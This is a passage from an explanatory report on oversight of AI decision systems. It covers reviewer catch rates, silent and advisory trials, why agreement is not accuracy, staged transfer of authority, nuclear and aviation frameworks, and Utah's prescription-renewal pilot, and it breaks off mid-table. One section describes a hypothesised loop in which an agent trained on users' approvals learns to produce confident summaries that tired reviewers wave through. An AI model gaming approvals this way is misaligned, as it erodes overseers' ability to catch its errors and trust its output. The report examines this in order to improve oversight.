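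Planting errors also makes errors more common, which probably makes reviewers pay more attention. In the office's highest band, 6,000 files contain 30 wrong recommendations. If reviewers checked that band and the office added 50 planted errors, errors would be nearly three times as common. The extra attention is a benefit while the planting continues, but the measured catch rate may not hold after it stops.

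At 20 euros a review, planting 50 files a month has a modest direct cost of 1,000 euros. A planted error must never reach a real applicant or patient, so the office should use fictional applicants and automatically block any letter or payment. It should tell staff that it plants files, but not which ones. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that managers may use the results to rate employees. If a missed error can cost someone a bonus, reviewers will concentrate on spotting the planted files.

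### Time, quotas and the freedom to refuse

Good tools help little if reviewers don't have time to use them. In the benefits office, doubling the time for each of the 2,000 reviewed files would cost another 40,000 euros a month. At 1,000 euros an error, the extra time would pay for itself if reviewers caught 40 more of the system's 360 errors, raising the catch rate by about 11 percentage points. The office could test this by giving some reviewers more time and comparing their results on planted errors. It can also give reviewers more time for each file by sending them fewer files.

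A minimum review time is easy to enforce, but a reviewer can easily evade it by leaving a file open while she does something else. The minimum mainly prevents the most extreme cases, such as insurance doctors who reject a claim in 1.2 seconds. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same, or that don't rise when cases get more complicated. They concede that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that staff may adapt to whatever their employer measures.

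Mitchell and colleagues also recommend breaks, shared shifts for long tasks, and moving people between AI-assisted and unassisted work. They based these remedies on older research into fatigue and automation and did not test them. For critical decisions, the EDPS suggests having two people assess a case, one after the other or at the same time without seeing each other's answers. Separate assessments do more to keep one person from influencing the other, but they double the work of every review, whereas the tiebreaker method uses a second person only when the first disagrees with the machine.

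Performance targets can undermine these measures. Mitchell and colleagues want employers to remove targets that reward volume and to stop people who gain from an approval from acting as reviewers. According to the EDPS, reviewers can use their authority only if they don't fear consequences for overruling the system. An employee who overrules a recommendation that later proves right has made a visible mistake, while one who approves a wrong recommendation can blame the software. An office could reduce this difference by judging reviewers on whether they followed the evidence in the file, whichever way they decided.

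Reviewers may also side with their employer without explicit pressure. The EDPS cites experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. The professionals were no more likely to follow recommendations from an AI designed to be fair than from one that was not, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. More review time would not solve this. The operator has to tell reviewers what they are there to prevent, and its own rules have to support that aim.

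Training can help if it includes examples of the system failing. The EDPS cites research showing that direct experience of failures reduces automation bias. Colleagues can also help each other spot problems. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that oversight depends on relationships among staff, developers and the people affected, and that a machine's confident output may discourage professionals from asking a colleague. This is an opinion article without measurements of its own, but teams could act on it with little effort by holding a short weekly discussion of overturned decisions.

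### Skill loss

A reviewer who relies on AI for long enough may become worse at the task she is supposed to check. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to point out growths. The centres used the AI only on scheduled days. The study compares examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with examinations done without AI in the three months after.

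The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 unassisted examinations. Afterwards, the rate was 22.4% in 648 unassisted examinations. The drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex. The detection rate for advanced adenomas did not change.

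In the later period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI and 22.4% without it. The rate with AI was no better than the same doctors' rate before they had AI. Budzyń and colleagues point out that some trials may therefore have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance had already declined.

Other changes could explain the drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted that the number of colonoscopies had nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, so the extra workload may have contributed (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). Budzyń and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to a pause in Poland's screening programme, which freed up capacity for other patients. The patients also differed between the two periods. Detection rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest, as would happen if those earlier rates had been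 unusually high by chance.

In a published reply with the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpret the result as "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise less of what the AI does well and give more attention to other parts of the examination. They consider this dangerous only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills they need when the AI is off or wrong. They recommend measuring performance with and without AI separately and scheduling regular practice without it. Budzyń and two co-authors, in their answer to the letters, described the study as hypothesis-generating and called for rigorous trials.

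A later Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. It found no lasting loss in how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
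| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they were using it, but after adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's unaided performance had clearly changed.

Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once doctors stop using AI, which would fit a lapse in attention better than a loss of skill. The Norwegian measure also leaves out small growths, and some of the less experienced doctors did few examinations in the last period. A hospital that uses AI on most days resembles the Polish centres, so the Norwegian result offers it limited reassurance.

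When clinicians practise without a useful AI, the patients they examine that day don't benefit from it. Simulated cases avoid this. In the benefits office, reviewers could decide 100 of their 2,000 files each month without seeing a recommendation. The office could then check those decisions to see whether unaided accuracy was falling.

### Designing work that does not depend on a human check

Mitchell and colleagues see skill loss as part of a larger problem with AI agents, which carry out many steps towards a goal with little human direction. The person who uses an agent usually has to supervise it too. She must follow a long plan, judge actions that happen faster than she can read about them, and approve so many requests that she stops paying attention. She also practises the work less as the agent does more of it. Mitchell and colleagues sum this up as "oversight degrades the overseer",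 and argue that current agent design makes it worse.

They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train an agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agent may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve. This would weaken the human check without anyone intending it. Developers would have to compare approvals with an independent measure of review quality, such as the share of planted errors that users catch, to break the loop.

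The evidence in this position paper is uneven. Research on automation supports the concern about attention, but much of the evidence on agents consists of programmers' own accounts, and the colonoscopy results conflict. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that she has to authorise, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. The second reply is weaker, because fast improvement could also make some errors rarer.

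A more basic objection is that some tasks need a different design, because no amount of support will make a person reliable at them. In 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. She was at fault, but the European Data Protection Supervisor notes that Uber's system also did too little to detect or prevent such distraction. People are likely to get distracted when their job is to watch a machine for hours in case it makes a rare mistake.

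An operator can redesign a system so that an agent can't delete records or pay out more than a fixed sum, which keeps a careless approval from causing the worst outcomes. Software can check anything that follows a fixed rule, such as whether a drug dose is below the maximum. An office can also make decisions easier to reverse, for example by continuing to pay support until an appeal is over. Mitchell and colleagues propose both limits on agents and automatic checks, but doubt that these can replace people, because nobody can list in advance every way a flexible agent might fail.

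That doubt applies less to narrow systems with known errors. If the tax authority's records marked one-off payments, the benefits software could leave them out of an applicant's monthly income. Reviewers would then not have to catch the mistake that almost made the cleaner lose her housing support.

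## What an advisory-only phase can and cannot prove

Before the benefits office lets its software settle any files alone, it can test the software while caseworkers still make every decision. In a silent phase, the system runs on live cases but the caseworkers don't see its output. In an advisory phase, they see its recommendation before they decide. Medical researchers usually call a silent phase a "silent trial", and *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) also lists the names "silent evaluation" and "shadow trial".

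### What each phase measures

A silent phase measures how accurate the system is on current cases. The office records each recommendation but hides it from caseworkers, who decide as usual, and an auditor later compares the recommendations with the facts. This prevents automation bias, because caseworkers can't copy an answer they haven't seen, but the office also learns nothing about how they will react when they do. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an NHS system that ran this way. Evaluators reviewed the hidden outputs afterwards and used them to choose settings and prepare the safety documents, but the trial couldn't measure automation bias.

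An advisory phase measures how well the person and the system perform together. If the system is right in 90% of cases, and reviewers catch 80% of its errors without overturning any right answers, 98% of final decisions are right. Without the reviewers, accuracy would fall to 90%. According to *TRIAGE*, a paper on evaluating medical AI, predictions hidden from clinicians can reveal drift without affecting care, but only a study in which clinicians see the output can show whether it improves their decisions or causes new harms such as alert fatigue.

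Neither phase shows what happens once the system acts alone. In both, a caseworker still rings the employer, finds the holiday payment and corrects the income on file, so next year's application starts from a correct record. A system acting alone would leave its mistake in the file, where it might cause another. Applicants also can't learn which wording produces an instant grant until instant grants exist. An operator can observe these effects only by letting the system decide a small number of cases on its own, with a way to undo the results.

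### Silent trials in hospitals

Hospitals run silent trials because systems often do worse on live cases than on old records. *The silent trial* (2022) describes a model that predicts whether infants with a swollen kidney have an obstruction. Its AUROC, the measure of ranking described earlier, was 0.90 in development but 0.50 on the first silent cases, no better than chance. The researchers found that the infants' ages, the side of the obstructed kidney and the image format had all changed. After they corrected for these changes, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent cases. If the hospital had gone straight to an advisory phase, its doctors would have received the chance-level predictions as advice about real infants.

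*An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller drop. The system uses a language model to find side effects of cancer immunotherapy in clinical notes. Its F1 score combines the share of flagged events that are real with the share of real events that are flagged, and has a maximum of 1. For current side effects, the score was 0.92 on old notes and 0.72 on 884 notes from a three-month silent trial in 2025. The two scores cover somewhat different labels, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The system's severity grades matched human review in only 62% of the new notes.

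Such a drop is common but not universal. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of medical AI after development and found that strong early results frequently did not last. In one exception, a model's performance stayed stable while a hospital monitored it in real time with its outputs hidden from clinicians. Another study found that a model's scores could lose their calibration while its ranking of patients stayed about as good as before. That loss of calibration could make a review threshold set on old data unsafe, and a silent trial that reports only AUROC would miss it.

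Silent trials also differ so much that readers can't judge the evidence by the label alone. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) summarises a review in which the university's researchers found no formal guidelines for running such trials. Some trials used measures with no clinical value, and others gave no details of how the model performed in the clinic. The researchers want silent trials to become mandatory before hospitals adopt AI tools. A hospital buying a tool that passed a silent trial elsewhere should ask what that trial measured. It should probably also run its own, because the researchers warn that a tool may work in one hospital and fail in another.

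### Why agreement is not accuracy

Once an advisory phase begins, the easiest figure to collect is the agreement rate. With e, k and s standing, as before, for the system's error rate, the catch rate and the share of right recommendations that reviewers overturn, it is

agreement = (1 − e)(1 − s) + e(1 − k)

The office sees only the total, and many combinations of e, k and s produce the same total. In these four cases, reviewers never overturn a right answer:

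| System wrong | Errors reviewers catch | Agreement rate | Final decisions wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 92% | 2% |
| 10% | 40% | 96% | 6% |
| 20% | 20% | 96% | 16% |
| 5% | 80% | 96% | 1% |

The first two rows describe the same system. It looks better in the second row because the reviewers catch half as many of its errors. Suppose the office has a promotion gate that requires 95% agreement before a system receives more authority. The system fails if its reviewers are careful and passes if they aren't. The same is true of the system in the third row, which is wrong twice as often. With this kind of gate, inattentive review makes promotion more likely, just before the office starts to rely on the system more.

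A rising agreement rate is equally ambiguous. If it climbs from 92% to 96% over six months, the provider may have halved the system's errors, as in the last row, or the reviewers may have grown tired and be catching half as many errors as before. A low rate does not prove that the system is bad either, because reviewers who overturn right answers also lower it.

Agreement among reviewers can mislead in the same way, because people who read the same suggestion tend to give the same answer, whether or not it is right. In a separate experiment, Gallifant and colleagues had 17 research staff label 20 clinical notes, some with the system's help and some without. They measured agreement on severity with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Alpha was between 0.22 and 0.51 without help and between 0.82 and 0.85 with it, but the accuracy of the severity grades did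 not clearly change. Help from the system improved the odds of a complete match with the reference answers by 45%, though the confidence interval ran from 1% to 108%. It also cut the median time per note from 428 seconds to 242.

Even published evaluations sometimes treat human judgement as the truth. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* covers 131 studies of commercial software that analyses eye images. In 29 of them, researchers compared the software only with human judgement and had no separate standard for the right answer.

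### Establishing the right answer

The office needs a source of the right answer that doesn't depend on the recommendation. Later events, such as a successful appeal or the applicant's annual tax return, sometimes provide one. Otherwise, a second caseworker can decide the file without seeing the recommendation or the first caseworker's answer.

The blinded second reader will also make mistakes. Suppose the only choice is to grant or refuse, the system is right in 90% of files, the reader is right in 97%, and their errors are independent. They will then disagree on 12.4% of files, and the reader will be wrong in about a fifth of those. A third person therefore has to settle the disagreements without knowing which answer came from the software. The system and the reader will also agree on a wrong answer in 0.3% of files, or more if the same payslip misleads both.

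Many operators re-examine only the cases in which the reviewer overruled the system. Suppose the system is wrong on 1,000 of the 10,000 files in an advisory phase, and reviewers catch 400 of those errors. An auditor who examines the 400 disagreements will find that the system was wrong in every one, and may put its error rate at 4% instead of 10%, because the other 600 errors are among the 9,600 files on which the reviewers agreed with the system.

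To estimate how many errors reviewers missed, the auditor can check a random sample of 400 files in which they agreed with the system. About 25 should contain an error, which suggests 600 errors in all the agreed files, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 370 to 830. Adding the 400 known errors gives a system error rate of about 10%, with a range of 7.7% to 12.3%. It also means reviewers caught about 40% of the errors, which the office can compare with its results on planted test cases. At 20 euros a file, the extra checks cost 8,000 euros. Without them, the office would put the system's error rate at 4%.

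### How many cases a rare harm requires

By the earlier calculation, 299 cases without an error support an error rate below 1% at 95% confidence, and about 3,000 support a rate below 0.1%. Both numbers assume that the office has established the right answer in each case. An office that only counts cases in which the reviewer raised no objection needs many more. If the system is wrong in 1% of cases and reviewers catch 40% of errors, they will object in only 0.4% of cases. The office would then need 748 cases without an objection to support the 1% limit, or 1,497 if reviewers catch only 20% of errors. It must also know the catch rate to calculate these numbers.

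Collecting enough cases can take years for uncommon types of decision. If the office receives 40 emergency housing claims a month, it needs seven and a half months to collect 299 and more than six years to collect 3,000. An operator can shorten the wait by pooling claims from several offices if the offices use the same version of the system and receive similar cases.

The worst harms are rarer than errors. If the system is wrong in 0.5% of files and one error in 50 would make someone lose their home, such an error occurs on average once in 10,000 files. An advisory phase of 3,000 files has only a 26% chance of including one. Yet an office that decides 10,000 files a month would cause about one such loss every month if nobody caught the errors. Showing directly that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take nearly 30,000 files without such a case. For harms this rare, an advisory phase can't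 prove that a system is safe, although it can reveal a bad one.

Operators and providers can work out these numbers before a trial begins, but few seem to. In the review of eye-imaging software, only 22% of the studies included a sample-size calculation.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

In some cases, the office never learns what the right decision was. If it refuses 1,000 applications, 100 people appeal and 30 of them win, it knows of 30 wrong refusals. It doesn't know how many of the 900 refusals that weren't appealed were wrong, so the true share of wrong refusals could in principle be anywhere from 3% to 93%. The success rate of the appeals is a poor guide to the rest, because people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, but those in the most trouble may be the least able to. The office can narrow the range by investigating a random sample of the 900 as if they had appealed.

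Hospitals have a similar problem with patients whom nobody tests further, and treatment creates a second one. Suppose a system warns that 100 patients are about to deteriorate, and 80 of them would do so without treatment. Clinicians act on the warnings and prevent 50 of those 80 deteriorations. In the records, only 30 of the 100 warnings came true, although the system was right about 80. El Arab and colleagues describe a study in which this effect made successful models appear to get worse. In that study, monitoring that accounted for the effect could prevent harmful retraining. A silent phase avoids the effect because clinicians can't act on warnings they don't see, but treatments they choose for other reasons still change patients' outcomes.

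*AI as an intervention* suggests that silent trials measure an early outcome that correlates with the one of interest. Some predictions are easy to check in a silent trial. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports a six-month silent deployment at a London children's hospital, covering 1,052 admissions. The model predicted length of stay when each child arrived, and the hospital could later compare the prediction with the actual stay. A benefits decision has no similar outcome that shows whether it was right. An early sign, such as a complaint within a month, is useful only if the office has checked how often wrongly refused people complain.

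### Easy early cases and new software versions

Operators sensibly begin a trial with simple cases, but the results then apply mainly to simple cases. Suppose the system is wrong in 1% of simple cases and 20% of complicated ones. If 90% of the cases in the advisory phase are simple, its overall error rate is 2.9%. If the office extends the system to all its cases, 30% of which are complicated, the error rate rises to 6.7% with no change in the software. As with planted errors, the office should report each type separately and weight the results by its normal mix of cases.

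Timing and staffing can also make a trial's results look better than they should. A trial from May to July misses people who apply when their seasonal work ends in October. Reviewers who volunteer for a pilot may be more careful than their colleagues and may have more time for each file than they will later.

A software update can invalidate the evidence even if the cases stay the same. If the office collects 300 error-free cases but the provider replaces the model twice during that time, each version may have only 100 cases behind it, enough to support an error rate below about 3% rather than 1%. The office should record the version with every recommendation, and its contract should require notice of changes. Even published research often omits the version, which only 35 of the 131 eye-imaging studies reported.

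Some updates don't require a new trial. If the office has kept 3,000 files with established answers, it can run the new version on them and have people examine only the files on which the answer changed. But if the provider has trained the new version on those files, the results will look too good. Old files also can't show how the new version handles this year's forms, or whether reviewers will find its explanations more persuasive. Running the new version silently beside the old one would test it on current files, and a short advisory phase would show how reviewers respond to it.

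### Welds, sludge and waste at nuclear sites

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) faced many of these problems in a regulatory sandbox, a series of workshops in which regulators and companies examine a proposed use before deployment. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) covers two applications of computer vision, reading X-ray images of welds and classifying radioactive waste, the second of which includes two separate tasks. Each model learns from labelled images, does a single job and stops learning once training ends. The workshops examined plans and did not run trials, and ONR states that the findings are not a formal regulatory position.

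| Task | What the AI does | Who or what checks it | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weld images | Separates clear images from those with defects, then acceptable defects from actionable ones | A radiographer reviews images with actionable defects and samples the cleared ones | Target: a 90% chance of detecting an actionable defect, shown with 95% confidence |
| Waste sludge | Estimates how runny the sludge is from video of falling drops | Qualified staff decide how far to fill the storage skip | Target: at least two of every three drops right |
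| Waste sorting | Picks out particular items by sight, replacing a manual step | A gamma detector, which uses no AI, checks the items' radioactivity | About 80% detection so far |

Only the sludge system is advisory in the sense used here. The developers will probably train it on a test rig by dropping materials whose properties they already know. That would give them correct answers that don't depend on the operator's opinion, although real sludge may behave differently. If the system judged 80% of drops correctly and its errors were independent, about 90% of sets of three would meet the target. But three drops of the same sludge under the same lamp may well produce the same error.

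The weld target is the current industry standard. To meet it, the system would have to find all of 29 test defects, or 45 of 46. Collecting even that many defects may be hard, because good manufacturing makes them scarce. ONR suggests considering data from other applications or artificial images. The developers train and test the models only on images with defects, so those tests can't show how often the system would flag a sound weld.

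Even if the system met the target, someone else would have to find the defects it missed. Suppose 50 of 10,000 welds have an actionable defect and the system finds 90% of them. It then clears five defective welds. If the radiographer samples 2% of the cleared images, the chance that the sample includes any of those five is only about one in ten. In ONR's summary of the application, which is looser still, the radiographer "would only sample review the AI decisions". If the sampling extended to images with actionable defects, the review would be a much weaker check.

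ONR asks developers to choose an "operating point", the balance between false alarms and missed defects, when they write the system's requirements. False alarms create extra work, while missed defects create safety risks that need some other safeguard. ONR also wants users to see how uncertain the system is and to know when they need to step in. It sets no confidence threshold for sending a case to a person, so a company that wanted a numerical one would have to derive it from its own costs and test results.

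The idea of phased deployment goes back to ONR's first AI sandbox, in 2023. The final report, ONR and the Environment Agency's *Regulators’ Pioneer Fund (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology)*, covers a robotic glovebox for handling radioactive material and software that helps decide which parts of a plant to inspect. Participants discussed using the inspection software first as an adviser that recommends parts for inspection, and later as a "supervisor" whose output is enough to skip an inspection. In the second role, outcomes are missing for the parts the software passes, because nobody inspects them. The participants suggested gaining experience first on equipment with no safety significance, and comparing the AI's results with those of a fixed model or a different AI run in parallel.

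They doubted how far evidence from one phase carries over to the next. They wanted an operator moving a system to a new phase to assume that the existing training data is inadequate unless shown otherwise, and to analyse the hazards of each mode of use separately. They also thought it was impossible at the time to quantify the reliability of an AI component. Where a failure could have serious consequences, they advised designers to assume that the AI will fail and to design the rest of the system to stay safe when it does.

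Adding a separate detector to catch the AI's mistakes can greatly reduce the evidence an operator needs about the AI itself. An operator testing the AI alone would need nearly 30,000 error-free items to show that fewer than one waste item in 10,000 goes to the wrong place. If the AI misplaces fewer than one item in 100, and the detector misses fewer than one in 100 of those mistakes, the combined rate is also below one in 10,000. Showing that both rates are this low, with 95% confidence overall, takes about 370 error-free tests of each. The detector's tests must use the kinds of item the AI gets wrong. In ONR's description, the detector checks the items the AI picks out, so the site would need another way to find items the AI overlooks.

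ONR's *Accelerating deployment of artificial intelligence in nuclear installations* (2025), the proposal for the later sandbox, suggests four signs that an application is ready: an understanding of how it fails, independent safeguards, experience from other industries or from mock-ups, and clear roles for people and AI. Agreement with human experts is not among them.

In the 2026 findings, ONR treats early operation as a source of evidence, provided the system can fail safely. A site could start with strict controls, count false alarms and misses during automatic sorting, and remove the controls that prove needlessly burdensome. Planned upgrades and gradual changes in the data can invalidate earlier evidence, so ONR wants operators to assess each change and decide how much to retest. The nuclear industry estimates that automatic sorting could save more than £400 million, which gives sites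 a strong reason to relax controls early. But a site may also need a control to count errors. If it removed the gamma detector because the detector had found no mistakes for a year, it could not quickly detect later mistakes.

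## Handing over authority in stages

Suppose the benefits office has finished its advisory phase and wants the software to settle some files alone. In a staged transfer, the office gives the software authority over a small part of the work and checks the results against conditions it wrote down beforehand. The office then extends, keeps or withdraws that authority.

### The parts of a staged transfer

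The office first has to define what the software may decide. It might let the software grant, but never refuse, housing support renewals for employed applicants whose rent has not changed, about 2,000 files a month. A looser definition, such as "routine renewals", would leave the provider to decide what counts as routine.

The next step is the promotion gate, the test the software must pass before it gets more authority. For a 1% limit on wrong grants, the office could audit 600 randomly chosen files that the software would have granted and require that no more than one is wrong. One error in 600 supports a true rate below about 0.8%. Two errors would put the upper bound at 1.05%, just over the limit. The office has to set the pass mark before it sees any results, because a manager who has already found two errors will be tempted to decide that two is acceptable.

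Repeating the test until the system passes has much the same effect as lowering the pass mark. A system that is wrong in exactly 1% of files has a 1.7% chance of passing this test on a single attempt. If the office runs the test every month on new files, the system's chance of passing at least once within a year is about 19%. The office should therefore limit the number of attempts or require a larger sample for each new attempt.

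Someone who does not gain from giving the AI more authority should judge the result. The provider wants to sell a more autonomous product and the office wants to save on salaries, so neither should pick the sample or decide which mistakes count. The auditor needs the correct answers as well as the agreement rate.

Sampling has to continue after promotion. Suppose an auditor checks 5% of the 2,000 files, or 100 a month, and the office suspends automatic grants when a month's sample contains three or more errors. With a true error rate of 0.5%, this rule would cause a false alarm about once in six years. If a new type of payslip pushed the rate up to 3%, the rule would have a 58% chance of catching the problem in the first month and an 82% chance within two. Until then, the software would make about 60 wrong grants a month. A larger sample or a separate check of new types of payslip would catch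 the problem sooner.

The last part is a set of conditions for returning authority to people. Besides the sampling rule, these could include one mistake that causes someone to lose a home, a change in the law, a new version of the model, or an audit backlog that leaves recent decisions unchecked. Taking authority away should require less evidence than granting it, because a mistaken suspension takes up some staff time while a mistaken promotion keeps producing errors. The office can suspend the system before investigating, then put it through the gate again once the cause is clear.

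This arrangement works only if the office has caseworkers to take the files back. At fifteen minutes each, 2,000 files a month take 500 hours, or four caseworkers. If the office cut those four posts when it gave the system more authority, its managers would have a strong reason to explain away the third error.

### Aviation's levels of authority

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI systems by how they divide authority between person and machine. Its scale runs from 0 to 3. The agency's 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, splits each of the three upper levels in two:

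| Level | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps the person take in and analyse information | Decides and acts |
| 1B | Helps the person choose a decision or action | Decides and acts |
| 2A | Carries out tasks the person has assigned to it | Directs and monitors the AI, with full authority |
| 2B | Works with the person towards a shared goal and can take decisions itself | Shares authority and can override the AI |
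| 3A | Decides and acts | Can override the AI |
| 3B | Decides and acts | Cannot override the AI |

The benefits office's advisory mode corresponds roughly to Level 1B. Its automatic grants would be closer to Level 3, even though they cover only simple renewals, because the scale measures the machine's authority rather than the difficulty of the task. The scale also separates two arrangements that an office might call "supervised". At 2A a person assigns tasks to the machine, while at 2B the machine may also initiate them.

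The levels classify systems so that a manufacturer and the regulator know what evidence and human controls each one needs. Good performance does not entitle a system to a higher level. A system that advises pilots at Level 1B can stay there for its whole service life, and even ten years of good advice would not qualify it for Level 2, where the design has to cope with different failures, such as a pilot who has lost track of what the machine is doing. The 2024 paper gives guidance for the first two levels only.

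In November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, a non-binding proposal on how to show that aviation AI is trustworthy, and opened it to public comment until February 2026. An operator in another field could use the scale to describe its stages, but would have to set its own conditions for moving from one stage to the next.

### Utah lets software renew prescriptions

The US state of Utah has tried a staged transfer with real patients. Doctronic, a company that runs a medical chatbot, wanted its software to renew prescriptions, a decision the law reserves for licensed professionals. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily suspend such rules so that a company can test a product. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* sets out the terms, and the state's Division of Professional Licensing is also a party. The parties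 signed the agreement on October 23 and 24, 2025, despite the word "draft" in its title. It ran for 12 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 more. Renewals began in December, according to The Salt Lake Tribune (2026), and the state announced the pilot in January.

The argument for the pilot is that people go without medicine because renewing it is slow. All but five of Utah's counties have too few primary care doctors in at least part of the county, and many renewals follow a routine set of questions. Doctronic also cited a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, co-written by its two founders. The company's software matched the clinician's main diagnosis in 81% of cases and the treatment plan in 99.2%. These rates measure agreement with clinicians in urgent care, so they are weak evidence of whether a blood pressure drug still suits someone who has taken it for six years.

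The software may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances. An appendix lists about 190 permitted drugs, including treatments for asthma, diabetes, high blood pressure and depression. Patients pay $4 per renewal, according to Medical Economics (2026).

A renewal goes through these steps:

1. The patient creates an account and proves her identity through an outside service.
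2. She photographs the pill bottle or an old label, and the software matches the name and reads the drug and dose.
3. The software looks her up in Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed medicines, to see whether a newer prescription exists.
4. It asks about the condition being treated, how well the drug works, side effects, other medicines, allergies, symptoms, recent changes in her health and whether she has had the monitoring tests the drug requires.
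5. It applies clinical guidelines and either approves the renewal or passes the case to a doctor.

Some cases go to a doctor whatever the software would have decided. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point, and a pharmacist who doubts a renewal can refer it back. Conflicting information, such as a newer prescription with a different dose, also triggers a referral, as do signs of a complication from the drug and clinical complexity above "predetermined safety thresholds", which the agreement does not specify. If the software can't read the label or match the name, the patient gets an apology and an email address for technical support. This protects against fraud, but a patient who has a smudged label and has run out of medication is still without a refill.

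### Three phases without pass marks

The agreement sets out three phases, each with its own list of "benchmarks":

| Phase | Physician review | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every renewal decision for the first 250 patients, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy | AI approval rate, agreement with physicians, successful transmission to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Every renewal decision for the next 1,000 patients, afterwards | The same, plus how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician |
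| 3 | 5% to 10% of renewals each month | The same, plus patient satisfaction and time to renewal |

Phase 3 also includes a quarterly analysis of escalated cases and a yearly review of the whole system.

The benchmarks list what to measure but include no numerical thresholds, so the agreement doesn't specify what level of agreement would be too low for Phase 2, or how many pharmacists would have to object before Phase 3 became unsafe. The state said in an April 2026 letter that the software must show "consistent safety" in Phase 1 before Phase 2 can begin. Officials will therefore have to use their judgement after they have seen the results.

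Utah set numeric thresholds for its next pilot, with a second company, Legion, which renews prescriptions for psychiatric maintenance drugs such as common antidepressants. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with Legion's software in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. That allows at most four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second. A system that physicians would disagree with 3% of the time in the long run has a 13% chance of passing the first stage by luck and almost no chance of passing both. The thresholds still measure agreement rather than accuracy, but anyone can check whether Legion has met them.

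Published accounts differ on what Doctronic's phases are. Medical Economics and JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* report that physicians review the first 250 renewals in each drug class, after which the software may act alone in that class. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that 10% of cases are checked in the second phase, whereas the agreement requires a review of every case in that phase. The Office's director can amend the plan in writing, so some of these accounts may reflect later changes.

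Under the signed text, 250 patients spread over about 190 drugs average 1.3 per drug. Commonly prescribed drugs would account for most of those patients, so the software could move to Phase 2 before a physician had reviewed any of its renewals for some of the riskier drugs. The agreement's appendix sorts the drugs into at least nine classes. If the press accounts mean those classes, the whole list would need at least 2,250 reviewed renewals, 250 for each class.

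Even 250 cases without a serious error would be weak evidence that such errors are rare. By the calculation used earlier for test samples, they would support only an upper limit of about 1.2% on the serious error rate, or roughly 120 in 10,000 renewals. If the true rate were one in 1,000, there would still be a 78% chance of seeing no serious errors in the first 250 cases. Adding 1,000 cases without a serious error from Phase 2 would lower the limit to 0.24%, or 24 in 10,000. These figures assume that the reviewing physicians would recognise every serious error.

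In Phase 3, physicians would not see 90% to 95% of the renewals, so the state would depend mainly on reports of harm. The agreement requires Doctronic to report any harm to a patient "of which Participant becomes aware", but a patient who is hospitalized with a bleed may not think to tell the website that renewed her prescription.

The state can take authority back by ending the agreement at any time, for any reason, and Doctronic then loses its protection from enforcement. If the company breaks its obligations, the Office can demand fuller reports and a plan to fix the problem, and the agreement lapses if the plan is inadequate. But the agreement has no automatic trigger for taking authority back, such as a set number of safety flags that would return the pilot to Phase 1. Officials would have to notice a problem and decide to intervene in a programme their own office had approved.

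### The first results

About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated none of the disagreements between physicians and the software above "minor-to-moderate" risk. The Office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, because it planned to measure most of them in later phases. Outside security testers found potential weaknesses under deliberate misuse, but the Office thought these weaknesses were unlikely to harm typical users.

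In May 2026 the state published results for the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* and Fierce Healthcare both give the physicians' verdicts. Applied to 1,000 requests, the percentages work out as follows:

| What happened | Requests |
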